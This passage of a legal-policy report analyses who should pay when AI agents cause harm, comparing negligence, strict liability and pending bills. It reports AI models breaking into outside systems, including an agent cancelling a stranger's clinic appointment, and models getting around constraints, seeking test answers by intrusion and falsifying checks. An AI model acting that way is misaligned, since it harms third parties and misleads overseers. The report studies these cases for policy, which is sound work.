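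Inferring carelessness from a malfunction is sound only if careful developers rarely have such malfunctions. A properly built self-driving car can obey a red light, so running one is evidence that its developer was careless. But if every leading developer's AI agents occasionally break into other people's systems despite good testing, a break-in is weak evidence that one particular company was careless. A jury that inferred carelessness from every break-in would in effect be applying strict liability.

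A court could go further and shift the burden of proof, so that the developer loses unless it proves it took reasonable care. The table applies these rules to the developer from the earlier example, which can pay for the whole $10 billion accident and takes reasonable care if it spends at least $70 million on safety. The success rates are invented, and the amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Suits that succeed if the developer was careless | Suits that succeed if it was careful | Safety spending it chooses | Damages it expects to pay | Expected harm |
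|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, victim proves carelessness | 25% | 0% | 0 | 50 | 200 |
| Negligence, jury may infer carelessness | 60% | 10% | 70 | 5 | 50 |
| Negligence, developer must prove care | 90% | 30% | 70 | 15 | 50 |
| Strict liability | 100% | 100% | 70 | 50 | 50 |

With these numbers, either repair makes the developer as careful as strict liability would. Victims are still worse off than under strict liability, because they bear $45 million of the remaining expected harm if juries may infer carelessness and $35 million if the developer must prove care. If releasing the agent is worth $100 million to the developer, it will do so under either repair but not under strict liability. These differences shrink as careful developers lose more often, and they disappear if no jury ever accepts a developer's evidence of care.

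A court could instead relax the foreseeability requirement, so that the developer need only have been able to foresee agents interfering with other people's systems, even if nobody had thought of medical appointments. More accidents would then qualify for compensation, but a developer that took reasonable care would still owe nothing.

Mandatory safety documentation would make fault liability less like strict liability, because courts could more reliably tell careful developers from careless ones. Kierans and colleagues take aviation as a model, where the software standard DO-178C requires records throughout a program's life. They also argue that American courts can already use voluntary AI standards to decide what was reasonable. Mukherjee and Chang would also treat an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of the care its makers took. In the clinic case, a court might look at whether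 the agent had to ask its user before doing something irreversible.

The best argument for making the records compulsory is that a company could no longer protect itself by not looking for dangers. California and New York have moved in this direction by requiring large developers to publish safety protocols. But Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that critical safety problems persisted despite formal compliance. A developer whose defence depends on paperwork will produce it, so courts will still need a way to judge the safety work it describes.

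### What courts have decided

The best-known suits against AI companies concern chatbots whose users later harmed themselves or other people. In these cases, a human decision comes between the chatbot and the injury, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that the negligence claims will depend on causation. The clinic patient would have an easier time proving causation, because the agent took the harmful action itself.

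In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025), the surviving claims included wrongful death, but the judge dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. A judge assumes at this stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling gives little indication of how hard they would have been to prove. The case settled before the court reached the merits. Lawyers still disagree about whether the ruling classified the chatbot as a product, a classification that could let some victims win without proving carelessness. Ramakrishnan reads the ruling as holding that it was a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question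 as open.

In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that the product liability claims never reached the jury because the court had decided that social media platforms are not products. The plaintiffs could still win because they had also claimed negligence. Social media platforms are only loosely comparable to AI agents, but the verdict shows that a jury can find negligence in the design of complicated software.

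The rulings against OpenAI in early 2026 were mostly procedural. In February, a California court coordinated a group of suits over ChatGPT. Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) counts ten suits, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve. On 13 April, a federal judge ruled that a related case under way in a state court was not enough reason to dismiss a suit over a murder-suicide, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Neither decision settled whether OpenAI had been careless. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a case over a teenager's suicide, the court had not yet resolved duty, defect or causation, according to Mondaq.

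*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight more suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in a single week of October. OpenAI has also asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A ruling could directly address duty and foreseeability, but it would concern a person's crime rather than an AI system's own act.

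## Whether frontier AI counts as an abnormally dangerous activity

Without waiting for a legislature, American courts could spare the clinic patient from having to prove carelessness. They already impose strict liability on anyone who engages in an abnormally dangerous activity, and a judge could rule that developing frontier AI is one. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) expected someone to make this argument in court eventually.

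### Blasting, wild animals and a leaking tank car

Blasting is the standard example of an abnormally dangerous activity. A construction company that uses dynamite must pay for injuries from flying rock even if it took every precaution. The owner of a pet tiger must likewise pay if the tiger bites a neighbour.

Courts take their tests for abnormally dangerous activities from the Restatements of Torts, in which the American Law Institute sets out the common law of the states. A Restatement is not binding until a court adopts it. Maine's highest court adopted the Second Restatement's rule in *Dyer v. Maine Drilling & Blasting* (reprinted by Open Casebook), a suit over property damage. The owners still had to prove that the blasting caused the damage.

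The Second Restatement gives judges six factors to weigh, which Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*, quotes in full. In plain words, they are:

- whether the activity carries a high risk of harming people, land or belongings
- how likely it is that the harm will be great
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether it suits the place where it happens
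- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

The Third Restatement has a shorter test, reproduced in *Strict Liability*, a set of teaching notes from Lewis & Clark Law School. The activity must create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Value to the community is no longer part of the test. The notes give the example of a farmer who burns straw, where the fire spreads to neighbouring land about one time in ten even with every sensible precaution.

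In practice, judges care most about whether precautions work. In January 1979, a railway tank car began leaking acrylonitrile, a flammable and highly toxic chemical, in a yard outside Chicago. The yard's owner spent nearly $1 million on the clean-up and sued the manufacturer that had shipped the chemical. The trial judge applied strict liability, but an appeal court reversed the decision in 1990. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that strict liability is for accidents that care cannot prevent but that a company might avoid by moving, changing or cutting back the activity. A well-maintained tank car hardly ever leaks, so he concluded that somebody had been careless and that negligence law was good enough. He contrasted this with an 1822 case about a balloonist who crashed into a New York vegetable garden at a time when nobody knew how to fly balloons safely.

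Many courts treat whether reasonable care would have removed the danger as the decisive factor, according to vLex's *Section 16.35 Reasonable Care Would Have Removed the Danger* (2016). In a concurring opinion in *New Meadows Holding Co. v. Washington Water Power Co*, Pearson wrote that a high risk of great harm is not enough by itself to make an activity abnormally dangerous.

### The tests applied to a frontier model

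| Factor in the Second Restatement | Training and internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of harm | Experts disagree | Experts disagree |
| Great harm likely | Only if a dangerous model escapes or somebody steals it | Enormous at worst, small in most accidents |
| Care cannot eliminate the risk | Weaker argument, because the developer controls the computers | Stronger argument, because safeguards are imperfect and users are many |
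| Not in common usage | True for now | True of developers, but not of users |
| Unsuited to the place | Hardly applies to software | Hardly applies to software |
| Dangers outweigh value | Experts disagree | Experts disagree, and many people benefit |

The easiest point for a plaintiff is probably that frontier AI is not in common usage. Weil considers training and deploying frontier models clearly uncommon because they need enormous computing resources. The trial judge in the tank car case measured common usage by how many people take part in an activity, not how often it happens, and so would have agreed. Ramakrishnan expects this argument to weaken as more developers in the United States and elsewhere learn to build models with dangerous capabilities.

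The size of the risk is harder to settle. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a careful developer's agent still has a 1-in-200 chance of doing $10 billion of damage. A judge might not call that a "high degree of risk" compared with straw fires, which escape one time in ten. But the Third Restatement's phrase "highly significant" could cover a small chance of enormous harm.

The risk must also be foreseeable. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) contrasts AI with dynamite, which is very dangerous but does harm within predictable limits. AI's unpredictability helps a plaintiff argue that the danger is harder to guard against, but it also makes it harder for the plaintiff to show that anyone could have foreseen the danger.

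Releasing a model raises a further problem, because courts have generally applied this kind of strict liability to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. Ramakrishnan cites a 1985 Oregon case against a gun maker, in which the court held that the danger must come from the activity itself, not from someone's misuse. According to the Illinois Courts' notes on jury instructions, manufacturing PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, is not an abnormally dangerous activity either. If someone stole a model's weights, the developer could cite a 2013 North Carolina ruling that merely possessing a dangerous but legal object does not make the owner automatically liable for a thief's crimes.

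A developer that runs its own agents is in the same position as a company that carries out blasting, while one that publishes a model's weights looks more like a shop that sells dynamite. Selling access over the internet is probably closer to blasting, because the model runs under the developer's control each time a customer uses it.

The doctrine therefore fits internal use best, but a developer can also do the most to prevent harm at that stage, for example by testing a dangerous model on computers with no internet connection. Once the developer has published the model's weights, it can do very little to prevent harm, yet courts would probably treat it as a seller.

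### Whether careful developers still leave a serious risk

Weil argues for strict liability on the ground that nobody knows how to make a very capable model reliably do what its developer intends, so a company can adopt every recognised safeguard and still release something dangerous. He cites Anthropic's statement to California lawmakers that in AI safety "best practices are the subject of original scientific research". He concludes that the remaining risk of catastrophe is high enough to meet the Third Restatement's test. But he concedes that courts applying existing doctrine mechanically would probably disagree, and that calling any software project abnormally dangerous would be "a substantial doctrinal innovation".

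In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil adds that some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". In such cases, a court could not name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan again answers that the release itself can be negligent. A developer that told a jury it had released the model despite having no way to reduce the danger would risk punitive damages.

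Negligence law can compensate victims when a release was too risky to be worthwhile, but not when it was worth the risk. If a court agrees that it was reasonable for the developer to spend $70 million on safety and accept a 1-in-200 chance of disaster, the victims of that disaster get nothing under negligence. Under strict liability, they could collect whatever the developer is able to pay.

The incidents of 2026 give Weil's premise less support than they seem to. Porcaro calls the OpenAI model's breach of Hugging Face a perfect example of an ultrahazardous activity, an older term for an abnormally dangerous one. The model breached at least four outside services, and OpenAI did not realise for nearly a week that it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach. But Porcaro also says that OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards. Posner would have treated the breach like the tank car leak,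 as an accident that ordinary care might have prevented.

Other evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond one careless company. Porcaro mentions a model that tried to break into the UK AI Security Institute's testing systems to find answers to an impossible task. Ramakrishnan cites a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which developers described models getting around constraints and falsifying checks on their work. These cases show that models from careful organisations sometimes attempt harmful things, but not that good containment fails to stop them. A serious break-in by a model that its developer had isolated and monitored closely would be much stronger evidence of that.

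### The argument from one-sided risk

Developers and users keep the benefits of AI while strangers bear many of the harms. Weil argues from this imbalance that developers will spend too little on protecting strangers unless they are liable, but it also supports a fairness argument for liability. Two drivers who pass each other on a road impose roughly the same risk on each other, but a blaster's neighbour imposes no comparable risk on the blaster. The clinic patient and the farmer under a falling satellite are in the same position as the neighbour.

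In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), which Ramakrishnan quotes, an English court reasoned that anyone who profits from a dangerous machine should pay for the damage it does, and that if the profits cannot cover the damage, nobody should run the machine. *Just Strict Liability* reaches a similar result from a different theory of what people owe each other. It argues that someone who hands a task to a machine has given up the chance to show real care for the people it affects, and should compensate them for harm even if using the machine was reasonable.

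This also answers the complaint that strict liability treats careful companies unfairly. A careful developer pays even though neither it nor the patient did anything wrong, but only the developer chose the risk and expected to profit from it. Careful developers would also have fewer accidents to pay for. The argument weakens for users if nearly everyone comes to use AI agents, since people would then expose each other to similar risks, as drivers do, but it would still apply to developers.

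Ramakrishnan has a better objection on behalf of careful companies. The public learns from a finding of negligence that a company behaved badly, and some studies suggest that damage to a company's reputation deters it more than the payment does. If victims can win without proving fault, they have less reason to investigate what went wrong inside the company. Ramakrishnan accepts that they would still have some reason, because they can win larger awards with evidence of bad conduct.

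### Social value and harmless uses

Calo predicts, according to Axios, that judges who see AI as socially useful will refuse to impose strict liability. The prediction is probably right, at least while the harms remain modest. Social usefulness is less convincing as a reason to refuse, though, because blasting for city tunnels is useful too, and courts still hold blasters strictly liable.

Ramakrishnan's version is harder to answer because it concerns individual decisions about what a model will do. Suppose a developer is deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If it must pay whenever someone uses an answer for self-harm, it will make the model refuse far too often, since it earns very little from each helpful answer. Shavell and Weil would use subsidies to account for benefits like these, but a general subsidy for AI development wouldn't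 change the developer's reasons for refusing these questions. The government would have to subsidize particular answers in particular circumstances, and no agency could run such a scheme well.

This is a strong reason not to make developers strictly liable for everything their models say. It is much weaker when an agent breaks into a clinic's booking system, because hardly anyone benefits from agents being free to do that.

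Most uses of AI are harmless, so some supporters of strict liability would limit it to the most dangerous systems. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would apply it to systems that are highly general, capable and autonomous, with exemptions that leave weaker systems under ordinary fault liability. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model bill that declares frontier AI development abnormally dangerous.

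Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone can say clearly which AI abilities are abnormally dangerous. The ability to attack a power grid without human help might qualify, but it is less clear whether the ability to find flaws in code, sophisticated or simple, should. The only sensible way to decide is to compare each ability's risks with its benefits, which courts already do in negligence cases. The answer may also change over time, because once many models can find such flaws, publishing another might help defenders more than attackers.

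A narrow category would also exclude many victims. Sykes notes that strict liability generally covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. Suppose an AI agent broke into a clinic's computer systems and a patient was harmed as a result. If a court had called frontier AI abnormally dangerous because it might help somebody build a biological weapon, the patient would probably still have to prove negligence. The patient would be more likely to benefit from strict liability if the court's reason was that agents break into other people's systems.

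To apply the Third Restatement, a judge must first find that the risk is highly significant even with reasonable care. Disagreement among experts makes that finding harder, and Weil himself expects the question to be controversial. His point that courts can wait for actual injuries holds only once a rule is in place.

### Misuse and financial harm

Ramakrishnan's most convincing examples involve a human wrongdoer. In one, a beginner learns enough programming from a model to hack into somebody's cryptocurrency wallet and empty it. In another, a university carelessly retrains a developer's model for diagnosing rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. Few people would want the developer to pay in either case merely because it released the model. The hacker or the university was in a better position to prevent the harm, and the developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee,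 or easily insure against, everything that others might do with it.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares AI with electricity. A power company may be liable if its badly maintained lines start a fire, but nobody would sue it over a customer's misuse of electricity. On this analogy, an agent's own harmful act looks more like a fault in the lines than misuse by a customer. Andrew never asked his agent to cancel anyone's reservation, and Anthropic knew far more than he did about what the model might do. Weil adds that AI developers can build safeguards against misuse, whereas a gun made for home defence can always be used for murder.

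A rule confined to harms that no human intended would therefore avoid most of the misuse objection. Ramakrishnan goes partway towards such a rule, as he is open to strict product liability for the most egregious kinds of malfunction. He still prefers negligence as the main rule because it has wider coverage, creates better incentives for companies near insolvency, and lets judges dismiss weak claims that threaten useful services.

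Many of the harms that AI agents do also fall outside this doctrine, because the Third Restatement's rule covers only physical harm. It would cover the patient but not the gym-goer or someone whose savings an agent stole. Porcaro concedes this but thinks courts could stretch the rule, especially when an intrusion leads to physical damage. Some scholars would keep the distinction. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would make manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries from the use of AI systems, regardless of fault, but would not extend this to bad financial advice. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, also favour different rules for different kinds of harm.

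### Treating an agent like an employee

Courts could borrow the doctrine of vicarious liability from employment law instead of classifying AI as abnormally dangerous. Under this doctrine, an employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it hired and supervised them. Some scholars would similarly hold the developers and users of AI systems liable whenever a system does something that would be a tort if a person did it. The rule could cover fraud as well as physical injury, and it would not apply to harmless uses.

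The clinic patient would then argue that a human assistant who cancelled a stranger's appointment to help a client would have committed a wrong. But it isn't obvious whether the employer is Andrew, who gave the instructions, or Anthropic, whose model carried them out.

Ramakrishnan finds further gaps. An employer is not liable for what an employee does entirely for other purposes, so if an agent shopping for party supplies defrauded a stranger in an unrelated conversation, the victim might have no claim. This gap matters less when an agent improvises a harmful step towards its user's goal, as the booking agent did. Published weights leave a more serious gap, because a model run by somebody else no longer works for its developer. The developer is then not liable as its employer, just as a charity that trains a young person for a job isn't liable for what that person later does at work.

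The rule can also produce arbitrary results when the alleged wrong is carelessness. Suppose a model tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. If it made up the answer, a court might call it negligent. If it took the answer from an unreliable database that the developer supplied, the court would have to ask whether the model should have trusted its own developer. Ramakrishnan argues that courts should judge the developer's conduct instead. He sees much less difficulty with intentional wrongs, because an agent that pursues goals can have intentions in the legal sense, whether or not it is conscious.

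An online post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, goes further and proposes treating everything an AI system does as the act of whoever deploys it. Anthropic would be liable for what Claude does when Anthropic runs it on Google's hardware, and a person who downloads a model and runs it at home would be liable for what that model does. Under this rule, Anthropic would be liable in the clinic case, and no one would need to decide who employed the agent.

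The post would extend the rule to criminal law, which drew most of the objections. One commenter said that a dog's owner should pay for the victim's stitches, but that nobody would charge the owner with biting someone. The post's author thought an AI system was more like an employee. Another commenter replied that prosecutors rarely charge a company over one employee's isolated misconduct either. The civil half of the proposal is much easier to defend. Its main weakness is that people could deploy models through companies with no assets, so a victim who is sure to win in court might still be unable to collect.

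Both of these rules are less strict than the rule for blasting, because they require conduct that would be wrongful if a person or company did it. If the agent had cancelled the appointment because of a mistake that a careful human assistant could also have made, the patient would probably lose.

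## How statutes and bills on AI set the liability standard

Legislatures could set the liability standard for AI harms by statute, where courts may take years to decide it, but by early December 2026 they had enacted very little. California had barred one defence in AI cases, and a European directive on product liability was days from taking effect. Nearly everything else was a pending bill, a draft or a template from an advocacy group. These proposals ranged from liability without fault to near-immunity.

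### Rules already enacted

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed somebody may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The standard of liability stays the same. According to Humanoid Liability, a website on AI and robotics law, defendants can still argue that the AI did not cause the injury, that the harm was unforeseeable, that the plaintiff shares the fault, or that they took ordinary care.

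Under AB 316, Anthropic could not defend itself in the clinic case by saying that the agent cancelled the appointment on its own. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent cancelling medical appointments, which is close to the same defence. AB 316 will achieve little if courts let defendants restate the barred defence as an argument about foreseeability.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, including AI systems that run as an online service. The victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

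Proving a defect in an AI system could be as hard as proving negligence, so the directive eases the victim's burden of proof. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. An agent that breaks into a booking system to move its user up a list has arguably malfunctioned in this way. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

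The directive covers only death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, and damage to private property or data, so the patient's injury would count as damage but the gym-goer's lost place would not. The directive might also not apply to OpenClaw's makers, because it excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

The most important defence for AI frees a manufacturer from liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough to reveal the defect. Member states may restrict this defence. Weil argues for strict liability largely because current science cannot predict some AI behaviour, but the defence could let manufacturers escape liability for the accidents this behaviour causes. The defence looks weak for break-ins by agents, because developers have already disclosed several and can test for more.

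The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have kept fault liability, but once a victim proved carelessness, a court could have presumed that it influenced the AI's output if that was reasonably likely. This might have helped a patient harmed by an AI whose developer had skipped a test with a 40 per cent chance of revealing the danger. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and did so later that year. Claims outside the product directive, such as those for purely financial loss, therefore remain under each country's own law.

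### The ARCH Act

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a much stricter text, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act). It is a model bill for American states, and no state appears to have enacted it as of early December. The institute's summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), argues that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when the evidence is inside a few developers' labs.

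The bill would make frontier AI developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The harm must reach at least one of these levels:

- the deaths of 100 people
- substantial physical injury or illness to 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage

The bill covers developers that have used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in a training run and control a general-purpose model capable of such harm. Plaintiffs can sue individually or as a class. The state's attorney general can also seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit when critical infrastructure is involved.

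Deaths and injuries count together if one developer's models cause them within twelve months, even in unrelated accidents. Suppose one developer's agents tamper with clinics' booking systems and 499 patients are seriously injured in a year. Each patient would have to prove negligence or find some other claim. A 500th injury in that year would make the developer strictly liable to all 500. A court could avoid this result by calling the tampering a disruption of critical infrastructure, which has no numerical threshold, but it could hardly do so for one cancelled appointment.

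The bill also covers more than its title suggests, because it adds up separate accidents. If a popular chatbot's wrong medical answers killed 100 of its many millions of users in a year, the developer would be strictly liable for those deaths. Ramakrishnan's objection would then apply, because the developer would have a reason to make the model refuse medical questions it could usefully answer.

All frontier developers whose work contributed to the harm would be jointly and severally liable, and would divide the cost according to how much each had contributed. The bill exempts deployers, application builders, cloud companies, users and universities, unless they are affiliated with a developer in the chain. These exempt parties remain liable under other laws, so the bill only partly channels liability to frontier developers. The exemption also covers a small company that strips the safeguards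 from a published model. If that misuse was reasonably foreseeable, the original developer would have to pay, and would have no right under the bill to recover anything from the small company.

The bill's provision on published weights makes a developer that releases weights strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of them or any model derived from them, for five years after the release. The bill's general rule has no foreseeability test and no such time limit. If courts read the provision as an exception to that rule, a company that published its weights would face less liability than one that kept them behind a monitored service, which the drafters may not have intended. If courts read it as an addition to the rule, the five-year limit would have little effect. The provision also refers to a "high-capability AI model", a term the bill never defines.

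The bill lists no defences. A developer could not argue that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design, which closes the gap left by AB 316. The bill omits even the Space Liability Convention's defence of gross negligence by the victim. As written, this is close to absolute liability, but the bill also declares frontier AI development abnormally dangerous "within the meaning of the common law", and courts might read that as permitting the usual common-law defences.

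The ARCH Act's greatest weakness is that it doesn't ensure that developers can pay damages. It doesn't cap liability, but it also doesn't require insurance or create a public fund. In the earlier example, a developer that could pay only half the damages spent less on safety under strict liability than under a reliably enforced negligence rule. The Act preserves negligence claims, but this doesn't restore the lost incentive because a developer that takes reasonable care still has to pay.

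The bill might make insurance harder to buy. To stop developers from shifting liability to their customers, it voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the Act. Read literally, the clause also voids liability insurance policies. A court would probably interpret the clause by its purpose and uphold these policies, but a state that adopted the bill should add an explicit exception for insurance.

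The clinic patient would do better under a second template, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, which does not require a catastrophe. It would classify frontier models as products and let victims sue developers, distributors and deployers for harm caused by defective ones. To decide whether a model was defective, a court would consider whether a person could have understood, directed and reversed what it did, a test on which Andrew's booking agent would do badly. A developer would also have to keep test results and logs for at least six years, and a court could count missing records against the developer.

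### Shields in return for compliance

Illinois SB 3444 sets its threshold at almost the same scale of disaster as the ARCH Act, but it would protect developers from liability for harms above it. Under the central provision, quoted in *OpenAI Backs Bill Shielding AI Firms From Liability in Mass-harm Scenarios* (Kyrylenko, 2026), a developer would not be liable for critical harms that it "did not intentionally or recklessly cause", provided it has published certain safety documents. The bill was pending in April 2026, with OpenAI's support, and appears not to have become law by early December. It will lapse if the legislature does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

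A critical harm means death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. The shield therefore covers the autonomous harm for which fault is hardest to prove.

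To qualify, a developer publishes a protocol describing how it tests for and reduces critical risks, and a report on the assessments of each model. It may redact trade secrets and security details. It can also qualify by following requirements adopted under the EU AI Act's provision on codes of practice, or by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models. OpenAI told Illinois legislators that a patchwork of state rules would create friction without making anyone much safer.

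The shield would probably reduce safety spending. If a court would find the developer in the earlier example reckless only if it spent nothing, the developer would stop at $30 million instead of $70 million, as it did when courts could not verify any further care.

The threshold also has the strange result that 99 people seriously injured by a careless developer's agent can all sue for negligence, but if the agent injures 100, none of them can. Published safety protocols would help a court recognise carelessness, but once the threshold is met, SB 3444 removes the negligence suit in which a court would use them.

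Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposes a more limited bargain in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would check whether developers met a heightened standard of care. Developers that opted in would be protected from tort suits over their customers' misuse. Several bodies would compete on cost and methods, with safeguards to keep them from competing by lowering their standards.

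Ball's shield would not clearly cover the clinic case, because Andrew did not misuse the agent. The developer would remain liable for what its model did on its own, which is what it has the most control over. The developer would also have to show an outside body that its precautions work, whereas SB 3444 mostly requires it to describe them. Ball's proposal is better for victims than SB 3444, although it depends on certifiers being willing to fail their own clients. ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025) also recommends studying how to combine liability with incentives for responsible conduct.

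Ball's paper also gives a good reason to doubt the 10^26 threshold that SB 3444 and the ARCH Act share. By the paper's estimate, algorithmic efficiency improves by about 400 per cent a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train now could be matched a year later with a fifth of the computing, so a new company could build an equally dangerous model and stay outside both bills. Ball would regulate companies instead of individual models. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill addresses the problem by covering any company that either crosses the threshold or controls a sufficiently dangerous model.

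### Proposals in Washington

The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and fix any harm. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects the policy to cause disputes over who pays.

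This approach relies on existing law, which in practice mostly means negligence. Weil told reporters that an agent could do something criminal "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The approach also conflicts with a federal policy framework described by The Fulcrum. Under that framework, developers would not be liable for third parties' misuse, and Congress would avoid open-ended liability. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has sued several AI companies, is more optimistic about existing law and told Axios that consumer-protection and product liability law can already address much of the problem.

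The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would extend the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and impose civil and criminal liability on developers and operators of AI agents. The existing law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent hacks without being told to. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) described the bill as upcoming on the morning of 1 October, and *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported later that day that the senators had introduced it.

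Accounts of the bill's standard differ. Roll Call describes liability for reckless design and reckless deployment. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be liable if it failed to adopt reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known that its agent could hack. This second standard is much closer to negligence and easier to prove than recklessness. Either version could help a company like Hugging Face, because the hacking law already counts the cost of investigating an intrusion as a loss, while ordinary tort law might not.

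Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, released as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026 (Targeted News Service), would drop the fault requirement. Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) adds that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue. It is therefore the federal proposal closest to what the clinic patient needs, and unlike the ARCH Act, it has no reported requirement of mass harm.

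An older bill, the AI LEAD Act, uses product liability. Senators introduced it in September 2025, and it had not become law at the time of writing. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary, the bill would classify AI systems as products and let victims bring product liability claims under federal law. But its section on design, as reproduced on congress.wiki, requires the claimant to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care.

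Senate negotiators have also discussed a federal duty of care. According to Reuters reporting relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in court. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks but had published no text by mid-September.

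None of the texts in the table is known to cap damages or require insurance. Any federal bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Standard | Who is liable | Harm covered | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 | In force | Unchanged, usually negligence | Developers, modifiers and users | Whatever existing law covers | All except autonomy |
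| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies to products marketed after 9 December | Defect | Manufacturers, and sometimes importers or sellers | Injury, private property and data | Undiscoverable defect; the victim's own fault |
| ARCH Act | Model bill | Strict | Frontier developers | Catastrophic harm | None listed |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Model bill | Defect | Developers, distributors and deployers | Whatever state product law covers | Substantial alteration by someone else |
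| Illinois SB 3444 | Apparently not enacted | Intent or recklessness | Frontier developers | Critical harm | Carelessness short of recklessness, if the developer published its documents |
| Ball's certification plan | Academic proposal | Existing law, with a shield for misuse | Developers | Mainly physical harm and loss of property | Certification, for customers' misuse |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced, not enacted | Reasonable care in design | Developers and some deployers | Harm from AI products | Reasonable care in design |
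| AI Agent Accountability Act | Reported as introduced | Recklessness or lack of reasonable safeguards | Developers and operators | Hacking | Probably reasonable safeguards |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft | Strict | Developers | Harm by AI agents | Reasonable care is no defence |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | No known published text | Duty of care | Developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic risks | Unknown |

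### Federal override of state law

If a state adopted the ARCH Act, federal law on the same subject could still override it, which is called pre-emption. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state's law, but it can direct federal agencies to challenge the law or withhold money from the state. Murphy and Senator Brian Schatz have proposed reversing the order, according to the Office of Senator Murphy's *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*.

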